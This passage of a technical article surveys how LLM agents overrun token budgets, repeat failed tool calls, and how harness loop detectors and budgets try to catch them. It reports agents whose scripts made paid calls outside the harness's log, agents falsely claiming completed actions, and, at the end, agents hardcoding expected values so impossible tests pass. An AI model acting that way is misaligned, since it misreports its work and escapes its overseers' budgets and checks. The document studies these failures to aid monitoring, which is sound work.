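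A limit on each agent does little here. If every session may use a million tokens, 248 sessions may use 248 million, and a parent whose subagent has reached its limit can start another. Limiting the depth of delegation does not limit the number of agents at each level. Even with at most ten subagents per agent and two levels of delegation, a single request can involve 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents.

Starting a subagent also uses many tokens, because each has its own instructions, tool definitions and history. Users discussing Codex in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* found that a subagent inherits the parent's retained conversation by default, and one of them counted about 120 subagents in a single thread. If the parent's conversation is 50,000 tokens long, 120 copies come to six million tokens before any subagent does any work. Providers often charge less for text that a model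 has recently processed, so the cost may not rise in proportion to the token count.

The budget therefore has to cover the first agent, its subagents and all the agents they start in turn. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) notes that Codex previously had no way to cap their combined token use. OpenAI added settings for a shared budget in June 2026. The source code change that introduced them, rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, specifies one token limit for all agent threads in a run. By default, Codex issues a reminder each time the agents have used another tenth of the limit. When the budget runs out, Codex aborts the agents' turns, according to *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (2026).

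The effect of the limit also depends on how Codex counts tokens. It applies separate weights to prompt tokens and to the tokens a model writes, and both weights are 1 by default. The example in the source-code change sets the weight for prompt tokens to 0.1 and the limit to 100,000. Suppose each call counts 50,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 written ones. With the default weights, each call uses 51,000 units, so the second call exceeds the limit. With the example's weights, each call uses 6,000 units, so the agents can make 16 calls within the limit. A developer who copies the limit without the weights therefore gets a much tighter budget than intended.

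A shared budget also lets one looping subagent use up everything, and Codex then stops the others even if they were about to finish. A developer could avoid this by giving each subagent a share of the total and letting it ask the parent for more, as long as any extra comes out of the same total. The parent would learn of the trouble when the request arrived, and could refuse it or ask a person while most of the budget was left.

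Even a budget for the whole tree counts only the calls that pass through the harness. In the image and video job, the agent had started ordinary Python programs that made the paid calls. Codex's request log showed none of them, and the user discovered the traffic on the billing dashboard. To count such calls, an operator can route all paid traffic through a separate program that holds the keys and checks the budget before forwarding each request. Any script the agent writes then has to pass the same check as the agent.

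## Why failed actions are repeated: ACT-R and language models

The accounting agent called a failing tool thousands of times. A budget would have limited the cost, but it would not have made the agent less likely to choose the failing call. One possible reason for the repetition comes from ACT-R, a cognitive architecture used mainly to model human behaviour. In ACT-R, using a piece of knowledge makes the program more likely to use it again, whether or not it helped. Experiments on small language models have found a similar effect when the prompt contains a failed call.

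### Retrieval in ACT-R

ACT-R's rules cannot read its long-term memory directly. A rule requests a fact by giving a partial description, such as "a method for repairing a record". The memory module looks for the matching fact with the highest activation, a numerical estimate of how likely the fact is to be useful. It then copies that fact into a buffer, a small store that the rules can read.

The base level of activation depends on how often and how recently the program has used the fact:

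Bᵢ = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each earlier use of fact i, with tₙ the most recent. The decay rate d sets how quickly the effect of a use fades. *Run ACT-R Simulation*, an online guide to ACT-R's settings, recommends a d of 0.5. The current context and random noise also affect which fact the module returns.

If no matching fact's activation reaches a set threshold, the retrieval fails. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that the buffer has a status field with values such as "busy", "success" and "failure". Rules can test this field and respond to a failure, for example by asking a person, but they cannot change it. They also cannot read the activation, so they cannot tell a fact that narrowly missed the threshold from one the program never learned. Laird suggests that future architectures might let rules read a retrieved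 fact's activation as a sign of confidence, but not change it.

The status field covers only memory. If no rule matches the situation, ACT-R does not report this in any buffer, whereas Soar creates a substate.

### How one retrieval leads to the next

Suppose an ACT-R program has two methods for repairing a record, A and B, in memory and last used each 25 seconds ago. It requests a method once a second and happens to retrieve A first. Without noise or context, the activations change as follows.

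| Moment | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first retrieval | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| One second after the first retrieval of A | 0.18 | −1.63 |
| One second after the second | 0.64 | −1.65 |
| One second after the third | 0.91 | −1.67 |

After the first retrieval, every later request also retrieves A, and each retrieval widens the gap between A's activation and B's. If the retrieval threshold is −1.8, B's activation falls below it about twelve seconds into the loop. A rule that then requested any method except A would get a retrieval failure, even though B could have been retrieved when the loop began.

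The formula counts uses regardless of their results, so A gains as much activation from a failed repair as from a successful one. ACT-R does learn from results elsewhere, because rewards change the utility of its rules and therefore how often it selects them. But if the same rule requests a method every time, its utility cannot distinguish A from B. The status field doesn't show the problem either, because A is retrieved successfully each time, even when the repair fails.

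The formula is sensible for most purposes. *Balancing Long-Term Reinforcement and Short-Term Inhibition* (Lebiere and Best, 2009) traces it to a 1991 study of sources such as email and newspaper headlines, where items that had appeared often and recently were more likely to appear again. The paper also notes that many earlier rule-based systems had refraction, a mechanism that temporarily prevents a program from repeating its last action. ACT-R lacks refraction, and a researcher warned in 2003 that its absence could lead to runaway loops.

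### Markers and short-term inhibition

ACT-R's usual remedy is to mark recently retrieved facts so that a rule can limit retrieval to unmarked ones. These markers, called finsts, last three seconds by default, and the programmer can change their duration and number.

Markers can turn a short loop into a longer one. Suppose the program has ten equally old methods and enough markers for all of them, and it retrieves one method a second. It retrieves A, B and C, and then the marker on A expires. A was used three seconds ago, so its activation is much higher than that of the seven untried methods. Without noise, the program cycles through A, B and C and never reaches the others. Longer-lasting markers would help, but the programmer would have to know roughly how many alternatives there are and how long each takes. Lebiere and Best object that safeguards built for one task make a program brittle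 when it moves to less predictable situations.

To find a more general remedy, they studied how often words recur in texts including *Ulysses*, *A Christmas Carol* and part of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. For words that last appeared ten or more words ago, the chance of reappearing falls steadily with distance, as ACT-R's formula predicts. At shorter distances, the chance is lower than the formula predicts, and immediate repetition is rare. The chance peaks after about eight to ten words, for both common and uncommon words. They found a similar pattern in a simulated learner's use of counting facts for addition.

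Lebiere and Best therefore subtracted a short-term penalty from the base-level formula:

Bᵢ = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ) − ln(1 + (tₛ/tₙ)^dₛ)

The penalty depends only on tₙ, the time since the latest use. The constant tₛ sets how long the penalty matters, and dₛ sets how quickly it fades. With the settings that fit the texts best, tₛ = 10 and dₛ = 1, the penalty is 2.40 after one second, 0.69 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. With these settings, the activation of a fact used only once before peaks ten seconds after that use.

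In the example with two methods, one second after A's first retrieval, A's activation is now −2.22 and B's is −1.95, so the program tries B next. But the penalty is limited, while frequent use keeps adding to activation. If the program had last used both methods 100 seconds ago instead of 25, A's activation would still be about 0.1 higher than B's, and the program would retrieve A again.

Lebiere and Best tested the new formula on ten facts with identical histories, asking the program to recall any fact up to 1,000 times. Under the old formula, it would have immediately locked onto one fact. With the penalty, it rotated roughly among the facts, although some gradually became dominant and others faded. The test contained no task that could succeed or fail, and the researchers had not yet checked the formula against detailed data on human behaviour. The result shows that inhibition can break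 a retrieval loop, but breaking the loop is useful only if another memory contains a better method.

### Failed calls in a language model's prompt

After a tool call fails, an agent's harness normally adds the call and the error message to the prompt so that the model can learn from the error and try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this works on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

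The main test used a simulated office with tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan introduced errors into correct calls, for example by misspelling a tool's name or leaving out an argument, and measured how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after the failure appeared in the prompt. If C is the earlier prompt, a the faulty call and o the error message, the corrective gain is

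G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o),

where π is the probability the model gives to writing a. A positive gain means that recording the failure makes a repeat less likely.

The average gain was negative for all six models. Among four candidate calls, including the correct one, the average probability of the faulty call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they produced the exact faulty call in none of the cases before the failure and in 19% after it, though two of the six models never produced it.

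To separate the effect of the call from that of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The call alone accounted for 83% of the increase. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the call added 9.9 to the log-probability of a repeat, and the error message added another 4.0. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the interpreter's error messages slightly reduced repetition, but having the faulty program in the prompt had a far larger effect.

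Gumaan attributes this to language models' general tendency to copy text from their prompt, though the experiments measured output probabilities and did not examine the networks' internal workings. Other results fit the explanation. Rewording the error message or adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference. Quoting the call again inside the error message made a repeat more likely, as did recording the same failure two or three times. Replacing the call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked about as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call.

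### Ending the loop without finishing the task

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with at most six steps per task. Gumaan ran each task once under each of six treatments, for 144 runs in all, and the model always chose the most probable token. A run counted as ending in a loop if it used all its steps and repeated an action.

| Treatment of a failed call | Runs ending in a loop | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks completed |
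|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error (standard) | 29% | 31% | 42% |
| Standard, with an instruction not to repeat | 17% | 24% | 58% |
| Standard, with a ban | 12% | 8% | 42% |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 8% | 16% | 33% |
| Description and ban together | 4% | 7% | 33% |
| Delete the failed step (clean restart) | 67% | 80% | 33% |

The software enforces the ban by setting a token's probability to zero if that token would complete an exact repeat of a call that failed earlier. It does this while the model is writing, so the operator needs control over how the model generates text.

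With 24 runs per treatment, the difference between 8% and 4% is a single run. The clean restart had a clearer effect, with 16 runs ending in a loop compared with 7 under the standard treatment. Deleting the failed step restores the prompt that produced the failure, so a model that always picks the most probable token writes the same call again. Random sampling would add some variation, so a restart might do less harm.

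None of the treatments that removed or blocked the failed call raised the number of completed tasks. In one task, the model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result to a file. It converted the distance correctly but then put an expression where the tool expected plain text, and repeated this faulty call until it ran out of steps. When the failed call was blocked, the model made the same mistake but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. This made each call different and ended the loop, but the model still didn't write the file.

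Suppressing repeats can therefore hide a stuck agent from a detector that compares calls. Gumaan also warns that an agent that keeps trying new calls after several failures may do more damage than one that repeats itself. If the tool sends payments, for example, the agent could go from repeating a harmless error to sending a series of different wrong payments.

The instruction not to repeat had the opposite pattern. Completed tasks rose from 10 to 14, but the drop in exact repeats was too uncertain to show a real effect. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. Besides repeating itself, the agent wrote ordinary prose for 18% of its actions, such as announcing that it had cancelled a meeting when it had not called the tool.

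### When a record prevents repetition

A record of an earlier call can also make an agent less likely to repeat it. Chen and colleagues took 300 points from runs of Qwen3-8B and had the model choose its next action with and without the record of its latest completed call and result. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

The two experiments followed different kinds of calls, which may be why this result seems to contradict Gumaan's. Gumaan constructed faulty calls that the models were unlikely to write until they saw them in the prompt. Chen and colleagues followed calls that the model had chosen itself and would often choose again from the same starting point. For those calls, the record showed that the work was already done. A clean restart removed that record, which explains why it did so badly. The models also differed in size, and Chen and colleagues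 did not limit their test to failed calls.

A harness should therefore keep a record that an attempt failed and why, but it may be better to leave out the exact text of the call. Leaving the text out is a drawback if the model needs to see what it wrote to find the mistake.

Keeping the full history in the prompt does not prevent every loop. Qwen3-8B still looped in 29% of tasks with it, and in 57% when the harness summarised the history each time it exceeded 4,096 tokens. Adding an explicit list of past actions to the summaries helped little.

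### Turning repeats into training data

Chen and colleagues also tried a harness that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the block. They therefore used a method called DeLoop to train the model to avoid such calls.

DeLoop finds its examples in the agent's own runs. A program identifies repeated calls by their signatures and treats each one as a bad choice. The good choice is the next action in the run that differs from the repeated call and is not itself a repeat. In the run where the agent counts clusters of online servers, for example, the bad choice is searching again and the good choice is marking the server as visited. Nobody has to label the examples or know the correct answer to the task. For Qwen3-8B, 83% of the examples came from failed runs.

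The training method, direct preference optimization, compares the two choices given the same history x. If y⁺ is the good choice and y⁻ the bad one, training reduces

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β controls the strength of the comparison, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio of the good choice's probability to the bad one's rises relative to the same ratio under the original model. In practice, training made both choices less likely, but reduced the bad one's probability far more.

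The main benchmark, CodeGym, turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. The table gives results on 300 tasks kept out of training, with summarised histories.

| Model | Tasks with a loop, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
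| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

The two larger models solved noticeably more tasks, while the smaller ones mainly failed sooner. Qwen3-8B's average run fell from 15 steps to fewer than five. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the trained model submitted an answer 24% of the time, up from 3.6% before training. It chose the recorded good action about as often as before, so it had learned to avoid repeating an action more than to recover from the loop.

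Submitting early saved effort without reducing accuracy on the tasks where it became common. But an agent that submits a wrong answer after five steps looks as if it has finished, while a looping agent is visibly stuck, so an operator who uses such training needs another way to check the answers.

Most of the useful repetition remained. The share of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls that returned new information rose from 30% to 70%, so the model could still check whether something had changed.

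Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B on examples from several environments. In BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, its loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% while its accuracy stayed the same. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, it still looped in 83.5% of tasks, down from 96.5%, and its success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

### A warning before the loop

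Duan, Shieh and colleagues report in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* that loops build up gradually and that software can detect the risk before the repetition starts. They measured action entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible actions and low when it strongly favours one. With two possible actions, the entropy is 1 bit if they are equally likely and 0.08 bits if one has a probability of 99%.

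In runs that ended in loops, entropy began to fall below the level of loop-free runs tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition. The researchers compared an agent's recent entropy with a loop-free baseline, using a statistical test of whether the recent values tended to be lower. They then tried two remedies during the run: raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, and summarising the agent's history.

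For Klear-8B-SFT, the higher temperature reduced the loop rate from 26.7% to 22.9%, and summarising reduced it to 24.5%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the higher temperature reduced the rate from 13.7% to 8.2%, and summarising reduced it to 9.6%. Duan and colleagues prefer summarising for strong models because it preserves accuracy better. Chen and colleagues found that summaries increase looping, but they summarised every long history, whereas Duan and colleagues used the summary as a repair, so the two findings need not conflict.

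The remedies did not stop most loops, especially in the smaller model. Low entropy can also occur when an agent is confidently working through routine steps, so a warning is a reason to check the run but does not prove that the agent is stuck. The operator also needs the model's token probabilities, which means running the model or using a provider that returns them. If an agent gets stuck within six steps, as in Gumaan's tests, there are too few steps for a gradual trend to appear.

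### How far the comparison with ACT-R goes

ACT-R and Gumaan's small language models behave alike in some ways. In both, making a choice once can make it more likely to be made again, even if it failed, and each further repeat adds less to the effect. The remedies are also similar. ACT-R can mark a recently retrieved fact to exclude it from retrieval, and a language model agent can be banned from repeating a failed call, but neither remedy provides a better method.

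A failed call has "activation" in a language model only by analogy, because the mechanisms differ. ACT-R stores a history of uses for each fact, and the effect of each use fades with time. A language model recalculates its probabilities from the prompt each time it runs, so if an agent pauses overnight and its prompt doesn't change, the failed call has the same influence as before. Gumaan found that moving the failed call earlier in the prompt weakened its effect only slightly.

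In the ACT-R example, erasing the latest retrievals of A would remove its advantage over B. A language model with its history erased can still arrive at the same call from the task and the tool descriptions, as the clean restart showed. Copying earlier calls from the prompt is therefore only one cause of repetition.

### Evidence from larger models

The finding that recording a failure makes a repeat more likely comes entirely from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. A line fitted through the six results reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan therefore rejects that figure as a prediction.

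Chen and colleagues measured loops in larger commercial models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini looped in 21% of CodeGym tasks when it had its full history and in 34% when the harness summarised histories longer than 1,400 tokens. With summaries, 48% of its looping runs failed, compared with 12% of its other runs. Difficult tasks may cause both loops and failures, so these figures do not show how many failures the loops caused. They also do not show whether copying a failed call caused the loops.

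Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of these three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. An operator can still count repeated calls and results in an agent's logs without access to the model's probabilities. To test whether Gumaan's remedies help that agent, the operator can run the same tasks with different ways of recording failures, then compare the number of repeats and the number of tasks completed.

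## Loop detectors in LLM agent software

Some harnesses count repeated calls during a run and can intervene, whereas counting them in the logs reveals a loop only after the run has ended. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, includes a detector that is on by default and can halt the agent.

### The OpenHands stuck detector

The detector reads the record of the agent's actions and their results since the user's last message. It looks for five patterns:

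| Pattern | Example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Same action, same result | The agent lists the same directory and gets the same files | 4 times |
| Same action, error | It keeps calling a program that isn't installed | 3 times |
| Monologue | It sends messages without getting a reply or doing any work | 3 messages |
| Alternation | Two actions take turns, each with the same result every time | 6 cycles |
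| Context-window errors | The history is too long for the model, and shortening it doesn't help | Not given |

In the guide's demonstration, the agent's task is to run the same directory listing five times in a row, and the detector flags the run after the fourth identical result.

The thresholds depend on the version. An older version of the OpenHands code checks for alternation over the last six steps, which is only three rounds of two actions. For a monologue, it requires three identical messages. For context-window errors, once the harness has shortened the history ten times, the code reports a loop if two of the last ten shortenings came directly after each other.

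The older version also compared shell command results only by the command and its exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded. If a status check returned "40% complete" and then "60% complete", both results had the same exit code and counted as identical. Four such checks could therefore trigger the alarm even though the work was advancing. The current version compares the content of the results, which avoids this mistake but misses loops whose output changes trivially each time.

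In OpenHands, an alarm can set the run's status to "stuck", a final state like "finished" and "error". Developers can change the thresholds for the first four patterns or switch detection off. They can also attach a function that runs whenever the state changes, for example to notify a person.

The first rule compares results, so it detects a loop only after the agent has performed the action four times. Operators who want to check actions beforehand can use OpenHands's confirmation mode, in which the agent waits for approval before carrying out each action.

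### One trajectory under three rules

Suppose an agent starts a build, waits for it to finish and then tries to fix a rounding error:

| Steps | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start the build | Running |
| 2–5 | Check the build four times | Running, each time |
| 6 | Check the build | Finished |
| 7 | Change the rounding rule | Saved |
| 8 | Run the tests | The invoice test fails |
| 9 | Read the invoice test | The text of the test |
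| 10 | Restore the old rule | Saved |
| 11 | Read the specification | The text of the specification |
| 12–16 | Repeat steps 7–11 | The same results |
| 17–21 | Repeat steps 7–11 | The same results |

The agent is right to wait in steps 2 to 6, but from step 12 on it is in a loop.

OpenHands's first pattern is an exact-repeat rule that fires when the same action has had the same result four times in a row. The second rule in the comparison comes from *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), a control method for agents that operate a computer's desktop. It looks for a block of two, three or four actions that immediately repeats. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the third rule as part of LoopRoute, a method for agents in text-based games. This rule intercepts an action that the agent has already taken twice in the same state. In this example, the state is the contents of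 the files and the last reported build status.

| Rule | Waiting for the build | Five-step loop |
|---|---|---|
| Four identical actions and results in a row | False alarm after step 5 | Missed |
| Immediately repeated block of two to four actions | False alarm at step 5 | Missed |
| Same action already taken twice in the same state | False alarm at step 4 | Caught at step 17 |

The exact-repeat rule ends the run one check before the build finishes, and it misses the loop because consecutive steps always differ. The cycle rule misses the loop because the repeating block has five actions and contains no shorter repeating block. It also raises a false alarm during the wait, because four checks in a row count as a block of two checks that occurs twice. A programmer could prevent this false alarm by ignoring blocks in which every action is the same.

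The state-and-action count catches the loop because restoring the old rule returns the files to an earlier state. The agent changes the rounding rule at step 7 and again at step 12, so the harness intercepts the third attempt before it runs. This works only if the designer chooses the right facts to define the state. Yu and colleagues left out the step number and the history because both change even in a loop. They also had to choose different facts for each game.

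*TIDE* detects cycles of any length. It stores a fingerprint of every state and looks for an earlier match, then counts the steps in cycles that immediately repeat. It analyzes finished trajectories to calculate the share of an agent's steps spent in loops.

All three rules raise a false alarm during the wait because nothing the agent can see has changed. Chen and colleagues' definition exempts only step 6, where the result is new. A detector needs a signal that the build is progressing outside the agent's view. A developer could provide a tool that returns only when the build has finished, so the agent doesn't need to poll.

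OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, a feature for agents that use the company's software kit, lets a developer adjust the rule for a single tool by exempting particular calls or specifying which inputs to compare. By default, the detector ignores intervening calls to other tools and restarts a tool's count only when that tool's inputs change. It could therefore catch the five-step loop by counting the repeated test command. But like Roitman's rule, it ignores results, so it would also count useful test runs after edits.

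Inspecting an agent's source code before a run also produces false alarms and misses real failures. Hou and colleagues found that their tool had wrongly reported six loops that had effective limits, because those limits were set by a framework's defaults or by code outside the loop and were hard to find. The tool also missed seven real failures that other tools had flagged.

### Repeats in different words

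A language model can repeat a plan in different words. The OpenHands loop detector compares the model's stated reasoning along with each action, so it misses a loop if the agent runs the same command four times but explains it differently each time. Comparing only the commands would have caught the loop.

Measuring the similarity of the text catches some of these cases. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on tests by government AI institutes from several countries. In the cybersecurity part, two openly released models, E and F, had to find hidden strings by solving security puzzles. The researchers used two automatic definitions:

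| Behaviour | Definition | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive action | The same tool with identical inputs in at least three consecutive turns | 28.9% of samples | 12.4% |
| Stagnant reasoning | Consecutive reasoning steps with a text similarity above 75% | 55.3% | 3.6% |

A sample is one attempt at a task. The similarity measure is the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union:

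J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If the sets contain the words of each text, "I will rerun the failing test" and "I will now rerun the failing test" share six of seven different words, so their similarity is 86%, above the threshold. "Let me execute the broken test once more" expresses the same plan as the first sentence, but shares only "the" and "test" with it out of twelve different words. Their similarity is 17%, so the measure would miss the repetition. Model E's figure of 55.3% therefore covers only nearly identical wording, and the true rate of repeated plans could be higher.

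It could also be lower, because similar reasoning is sometimes appropriate, such as when an agent works through a list. The definition of repetitive action has a similar weakness because it ignores the results of the calls, so three checks on a running build would count as repetitive.

In one example of stagnant reasoning, the agent wrote in two consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system was not responding to its tool calls, and each time it called the tool for giving up. The agent had recognised an impasse and was trying to stop, so the useful response was to end the run and inspect the system. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

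More varied behaviour did not lead to better results either. At a temperature of 1.15 instead of 0.55, Model E produced about 142% more distinct tool messages, but its average score was about 39% lower.

Detectors that examine the model's text can also mistake valid output for a loop. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user had asked for an internet address in binary form. The repetition detector cut off the correct answer, which contained a long run of zeros.

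### Warning the model

The mildest response to a detected loop is to add a warning to the prompt, but small models often fail to act on it. Lee and Choi tested a method in which the agent's own model reviews its recent steps and, if it finds a loop, adds an instruction to change approach. They ran it on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model small enough to run on local hardware. After the warning, the agent repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of cases ended in failure. The warnings raised the share of completed tasks from 35.3% to 37.0%.

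A harness can base a loop warning on its execution record, without an extra model call. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a coding harness whose detector checks this record for patterns such as a repeated failing command or repeated reading without an edit. In one run, the detector fired after the model repeated a call from seven turns earlier without having changed any source file. The harness then sent the model a message to stop repeating itself and change its approach.

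Lewis compared the full harness with a version that kept the whole history in the prompt and stopped when the prompt was full. Both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 software repair tasks, with a limit of 20,480 tokens. The full harness raised the average share of target tests fixed from 28% to 49% and the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72.

These gains do not show that the warnings work, because the full harness also shortened old tool results and corrected some faulty commands, and Lewis did not test the detector separately. The detector found a problem in only 31 runs, while the harness shortened results in 140. The warnings therefore cannot account for all 34 tasks that the full harness solved and the simpler version did not. With room for 262,144 tokens, the full harness solved 101 tasks and the simpler version 102, which suggests that the gains came mainly from saving space.

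### Replacing the repeated action

CANDID replaces the repeated action instead of warning the model. At each step, a rule compares the agent's proposed action with its recent ones to check for short cycles, repeated clicks near the same spot, repeated scrolling or waiting, and repeated typing of the same text.

These rules flag many harmless repeats, so the agent's own model must confirm the loop. The model receives the task, the current screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action, but not the rule's finding, which might bias its answer. If it confirms the loop, the harness prompts it for four candidate actions. The harness then removes duplicates, invalid actions, claims that the task is finished and actions that match the loop, and the model chooses from the rest.

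For example, one agent kept pressing the keys for "paste" although the clipboard was empty. Another candidate action from the same model was to type the web address directly. The model could produce a useful action but kept selecting the wrong one.

With CANDID, which also includes a check that prevents the agent from finishing too early, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B completed 38.8% of the OSWorld tasks, compared with 35.3% without it. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B used only the loop check and improved from 32.8% to 34.8%. Both of these figures are averages over five runs, and results varied by about one percentage point between runs, so the gain is modest. With the larger model, the loop check alone reduced loops but increased false claims of completion. DeLoop training had a similar side effect.

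CANDID can fail to stop a repeated action, because the harness carries out the original action if the filter removes all four candidates. In one analysis, the recovery procedure ran at 26.6% of all steps and replaced the agent's action in only 57.1% of those cases. A person alerted each time would have to respond at about every fourth step. The alarms were still a useful sign of failure, since the agent completed only 34 of the 192 tasks in which the procedure ran.

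### Handing control to another model

LoopRoute gives control to a more capable model when it detects a loop. The default controller is Jev, a fast and inexpensive model that picks an action from a list without writing reasoning. If Jev proposes an action for the third time in the same state, the harness discards the proposal and an LLM chooses up to two actions. Jev then resumes with the updated history.

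In one household task, the agent had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. Jev had put the tomato there without cooling it and kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. LoopRoute intercepted the third proposal to examine the microwave, and the LLM opened the door and took out the tomato. Jev then finished the task at step 34, whereas on its own it had reached the 100-step limit without finishing.

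Yu and colleagues tested LoopRoute with seven LLMs on 134 household tasks, 100 navigation tasks and 100 cooking games. They also tested two ways of blocking repeats without an LLM.

| Control method | Household | Navigation | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, taking its next-best action instead of a repeat | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, choosing again without the repeated action | 82.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
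| Jev with LoopRoute, average | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| LLM alone, average | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Blocking nearly eliminated repetition in the navigation tasks. Jev alone took 5,462 actions that it had already taken at least twice in the same state, and the two blocking methods cut this to 42 and 37. LoopRoute with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still allowed 282 of these repeats, but it completed 97 tasks instead of 62. As in Gumaan's tests, preventing repeats did not give the agent a better plan.

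A control experiment tested whether help from GLM-5.3 at random steps would work as well as LoopRoute. With about the same number of LLM actions per task, random help completed 74% of the navigation tasks and LoopRoute completed 99%. Random help lasted only one action at a time, so some of the difference may come from LoopRoute's second action rather than its timing.

LoopRoute reduced the average cost by 71% in the household tasks, 31% in navigation and 46% in cooking, compared with using an LLM throughout. However, how often the harness calls the LLM depends on the default model. With Laya, a very weak model, success in the household tasks rose from 0% to 95.5%, but the harness sent 2,199 requests to the LLM, compared with 2,941 when the LLM did everything.

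Some mistakes in the cooking games are irreversible, such as destroying an ingredient. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games on its own but only 83 with LoopRoute. In each of the other 17, Jev made a mistake that no later help could undo. A loop detector cannot prevent damage from an action the agent takes only once, so irreversible actions need a separate check beforehand.

### Choosing a threshold

LoopRoute and CANDID both normally act on the third attempt. Yu and colleagues tried other thresholds on 60 additional tasks. With a threshold of two attempts, the agent completed 53 tasks, the same as with three, but needed 1,006 LLM requests instead of 833. With a threshold of four, it completed only 47 tasks. It also needed 975 requests, more than with a threshold of three, perhaps because the agent needed more help by then.

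CANDID had almost no benefit when it acted on the second attempt. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 33.0% of tasks with this setting, compared with 32.8% without CANDID and about 35% when CANDID acted on the third, fourth or fifth attempt.

The consequences of a false alarm could explain the difference. In LoopRoute, a false alarm briefly hands control to a more capable model, which costs money but does little harm. In CANDID, it may lead a weak model to replace a sensible action with a worse one. By Anderson and colleagues' condition for useful monitoring, monitoring can therefore remain useful with more false alarms in LoopRoute than in CANDID.

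The same threshold can also produce very different alarm rates. In Lewis's main test, 45 of 2,193 checks (about 2%) raised an alarm. On another set of software tasks, with an earlier version of the harness, 2,464 of 10,109 checks (24%) did. An operator who wants to send alarms to a person should therefore first measure how often they occur in the agent's actual work.

Confidence scores did not improve the timing of LoopRoute's LLM calls. Yu and colleagues added a rule that also called the LLM when Jev's reported confidence was below 0.15. The number of requests rose from 230 to 399, but the agent still completed 127 of the 134 household tasks.

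### When to end the run

Blocking an action does not stop an agent from proposing it again. OpenRouter warns that if a developer sets a threshold for blocking but none for stopping the run, the model can retry the blocked call indefinitely unless another limit applies. Each attempt still costs money because the model has to write the call.

Ending the run stops a loop regardless of what the model does, but a false alarm interrupts useful work. OpenRouter lets developers set a different threshold for each response to a loop. For example, the harness could record the second repeat, block the third, bring in a stronger model for one turn at the fourth and end the run at the fifth. Developers can also limit how often the stronger model takes over, since it might fail to break the loop too.

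After a stop, the user can redirect the agent with a new message. OpenRouter then lifts the stop but keeps its counts, so it can react quickly if the agent returns to the same call. OpenHands checks only events after the latest user message, so the agent can repeat the action four more times before the detector reacts. The OpenHands approach works well when the user has fixed the problem and wants the agent to try again, but the same loop can restart if the message only asks the agent to continue.

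## Agents facing a task they cannot do: ask, stop or cheat

A loop detector only catches agents that repeat themselves, but an agent that cannot do its task may make the task look finished. Suppose the specification requires invoices to be rounded to the nearest cent, but one test expects a different amount. The agent can ask which is right, or stop and report the conflict. It can also add a line of code that returns the expected amount for that invoice. The test then passes and the run ends normally, well within its budget and with no repeated calls.

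### Tests that no correct program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models cheat in this way. They took 103 algorithm problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. They then had a language model alter the tests in two ways:

- In the one-off version, one test expects a wrong result. For example, a function should count certain integers in a range, the correct count is 2, and the altered test demands 3.
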